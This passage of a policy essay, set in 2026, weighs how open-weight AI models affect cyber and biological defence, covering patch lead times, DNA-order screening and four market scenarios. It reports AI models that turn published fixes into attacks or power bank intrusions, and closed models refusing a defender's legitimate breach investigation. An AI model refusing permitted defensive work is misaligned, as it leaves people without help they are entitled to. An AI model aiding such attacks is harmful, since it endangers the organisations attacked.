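### Is four to seven months enough?

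If the models are going to spread anyway, defenders can use the time before they do. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, but gave trusted defenders early access through Project Glasswing. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3's weights came out four to five months later.

Z.ai's two-week delay adds roughly a tenth to the lag of four to seven months that AISI found for hacking ability.

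Whether this is enough depends on the slowest step in a repair. Someone has to find and report the flaw, then write, test and publish a fix, and every user has to install it. Suppose the company that makes a clinic's records software finds a serious flaw two months after getting early access and publishes a fix in the fourth month. The clinic's contractor installs updates every quarter and installs this one in the sixth month. If the lag is seven months, the clinic has a month to spare, but if it is four, the clinic is exposed for two months, and attackers can use the published fix to locate the flaw during that time. GLM-5.3 has already turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks.

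A browser that updates itself within days would be in a much better position than the clinic. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't change its systems that fast. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, is more optimistic and says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. He is right about flaws in shared software, because one fix protects everybody who installs it, but each organisation has to fix its own weak passwords and badly configured networks.

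In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, along with other financial institutions, within days. The attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for probing networks, powered by a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee. This is discouraging because big banks have far more security staff than clinics. But attacks that early repairs prevented don't make the news, so we can't tell from one wave of break-ins how much the preparation helped.

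A few months would help much less against biological attacks. Amodei worries that capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while the defence would take years even in the best case. He gives the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme. If he is right, the useful preparations are those that work whichever virus is used.

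One such measure is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which Özcan and colleagues want to make more rigorous. DNA suppliers can check each order and refuse to make dangerous sequences. This works whichever AI model the customer used, and it requires no control over copies of the weights. But nearly every supplier has to take part, because a customer turned away by one can try another.

All of this relies on closed developers reaching a dangerous capability first and sharing it with defenders. If an open-weight developer reached it first and published the model immediately, attackers and defenders would get access on the same day.

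### Reasons to want the models to survive

Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't reduce what is available to others and it is hard to keep people from using it. Published weights fit this description, though the servers that run them don't. The surviving models could be worth a lot to people who rely on AI.

Continuity is the simplest benefit. In mid-June 2026, days after the US order that shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Z.ai promoted GLM-5.2 as a model that nobody could revoke once people had downloaded it. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) calls this "supply certainty" and notes that users must handle the computing, operations and compliance themselves. A clinic outside the United States had good reason to want that certainty that week. Locally run models also keep working through cloud and internet outages.

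Open-weight models may also limit how much power a few companies can gather. Brookings warns that if a handful of closed providers dominated American AI, they could shape the rules in their favour and keep out competitors. A customer who can switch to a good open-weight model can more easily refuse a price rise or a change of terms. But most of the strongest open-weight models come from a few Chinese companies, so some of the power may move to them.

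Hugging Face's experience in July is the best-documented case of an open-weight model helping a defender. After OpenAI's models broke into its systems, its staff first tried to investigate with Claude Opus and Fable, but both refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish between analyzing an attack and launching one. The staff then used Nvidia's compressed version of GLM-5.2, which helped them reconstruct the break-in.

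GLM-5.2 was useful there partly because, as SaferAI had found, it rarely refuses requests, which also makes it attractive to attackers. So the case is good evidence that some defenders need a model that won't refuse them, but not that everyone does. OpenAI and Anthropic let organisations register to use their most capable models for security work, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and with that access Hugging Face might not have needed GLM-5.2. However, a victim has to arrange the access before the attack, it lasts only as long as the company providing it, and in July one of the two companies had also built the attacking models.

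### Safeguards, restrictions and preparation in the four cases

| Case | Safeguards before release | Restrictions on distribution and use | Preparation by defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| One closed developer fails | Open-weight developers can continue as before | Still reach hosts, but disrupt more people as customers move to open weights | Other closed developers still provide a lead; the failed company's early-access programme may end |
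| Industry-wide crash | Fewer new models to test, and less money for testing | Weaken as cheap servers spread to more owners | Defenders can catch up with models that hardly improve, if someone pays for repairs |
| Buyout, or a decision to stop publishing | The owner can withhold the next model but not the last | Depend partly on who owns the download platform | The lead may grow if the best open-weight developers stop publishing |
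| Government withdraws a closed model | Doesn't affect published weights | Users move to models that orders can't fully reach | Defenders lose the withdrawn model as well |

A crash would change preparation the most. At present attackers get a better open-weight model every few months, so defenders never finish preparing. If the best available model stayed the same for two years, defenders could use it to find and fix the flaws in their own systems that attackers would find with it, and those fixes would last. Hospitals that can't keep up now might manage this, although a crash would also leave less money for security staff.

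When progress resumed after a crash, there might be no closed developer ahead of the open ones to give a warning. The only head start would then be however long an open-weight developer chose to wait before publishing. A two-week delay would be far too short for a clinic that updates its software every quarter.

After a buyout, much depends on which company was bought. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face in 2027, an American ban on downloads would have to work through a platform owned by Nvidia, whose chief executive publicised the letter against restrictions. Nvidia would presumably obey the ban but would have a strong reason to lobby against it.

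Repeating the June order against Anthropic would now have a worse side effect. In June, no open-weight model could build complete attacks on software by itself, but GLM-5.3 can. If the government withdrew the strongest closed models again, attackers could keep using GLM-5.3 while defenders lost the better tools they use to stay ahead of it.
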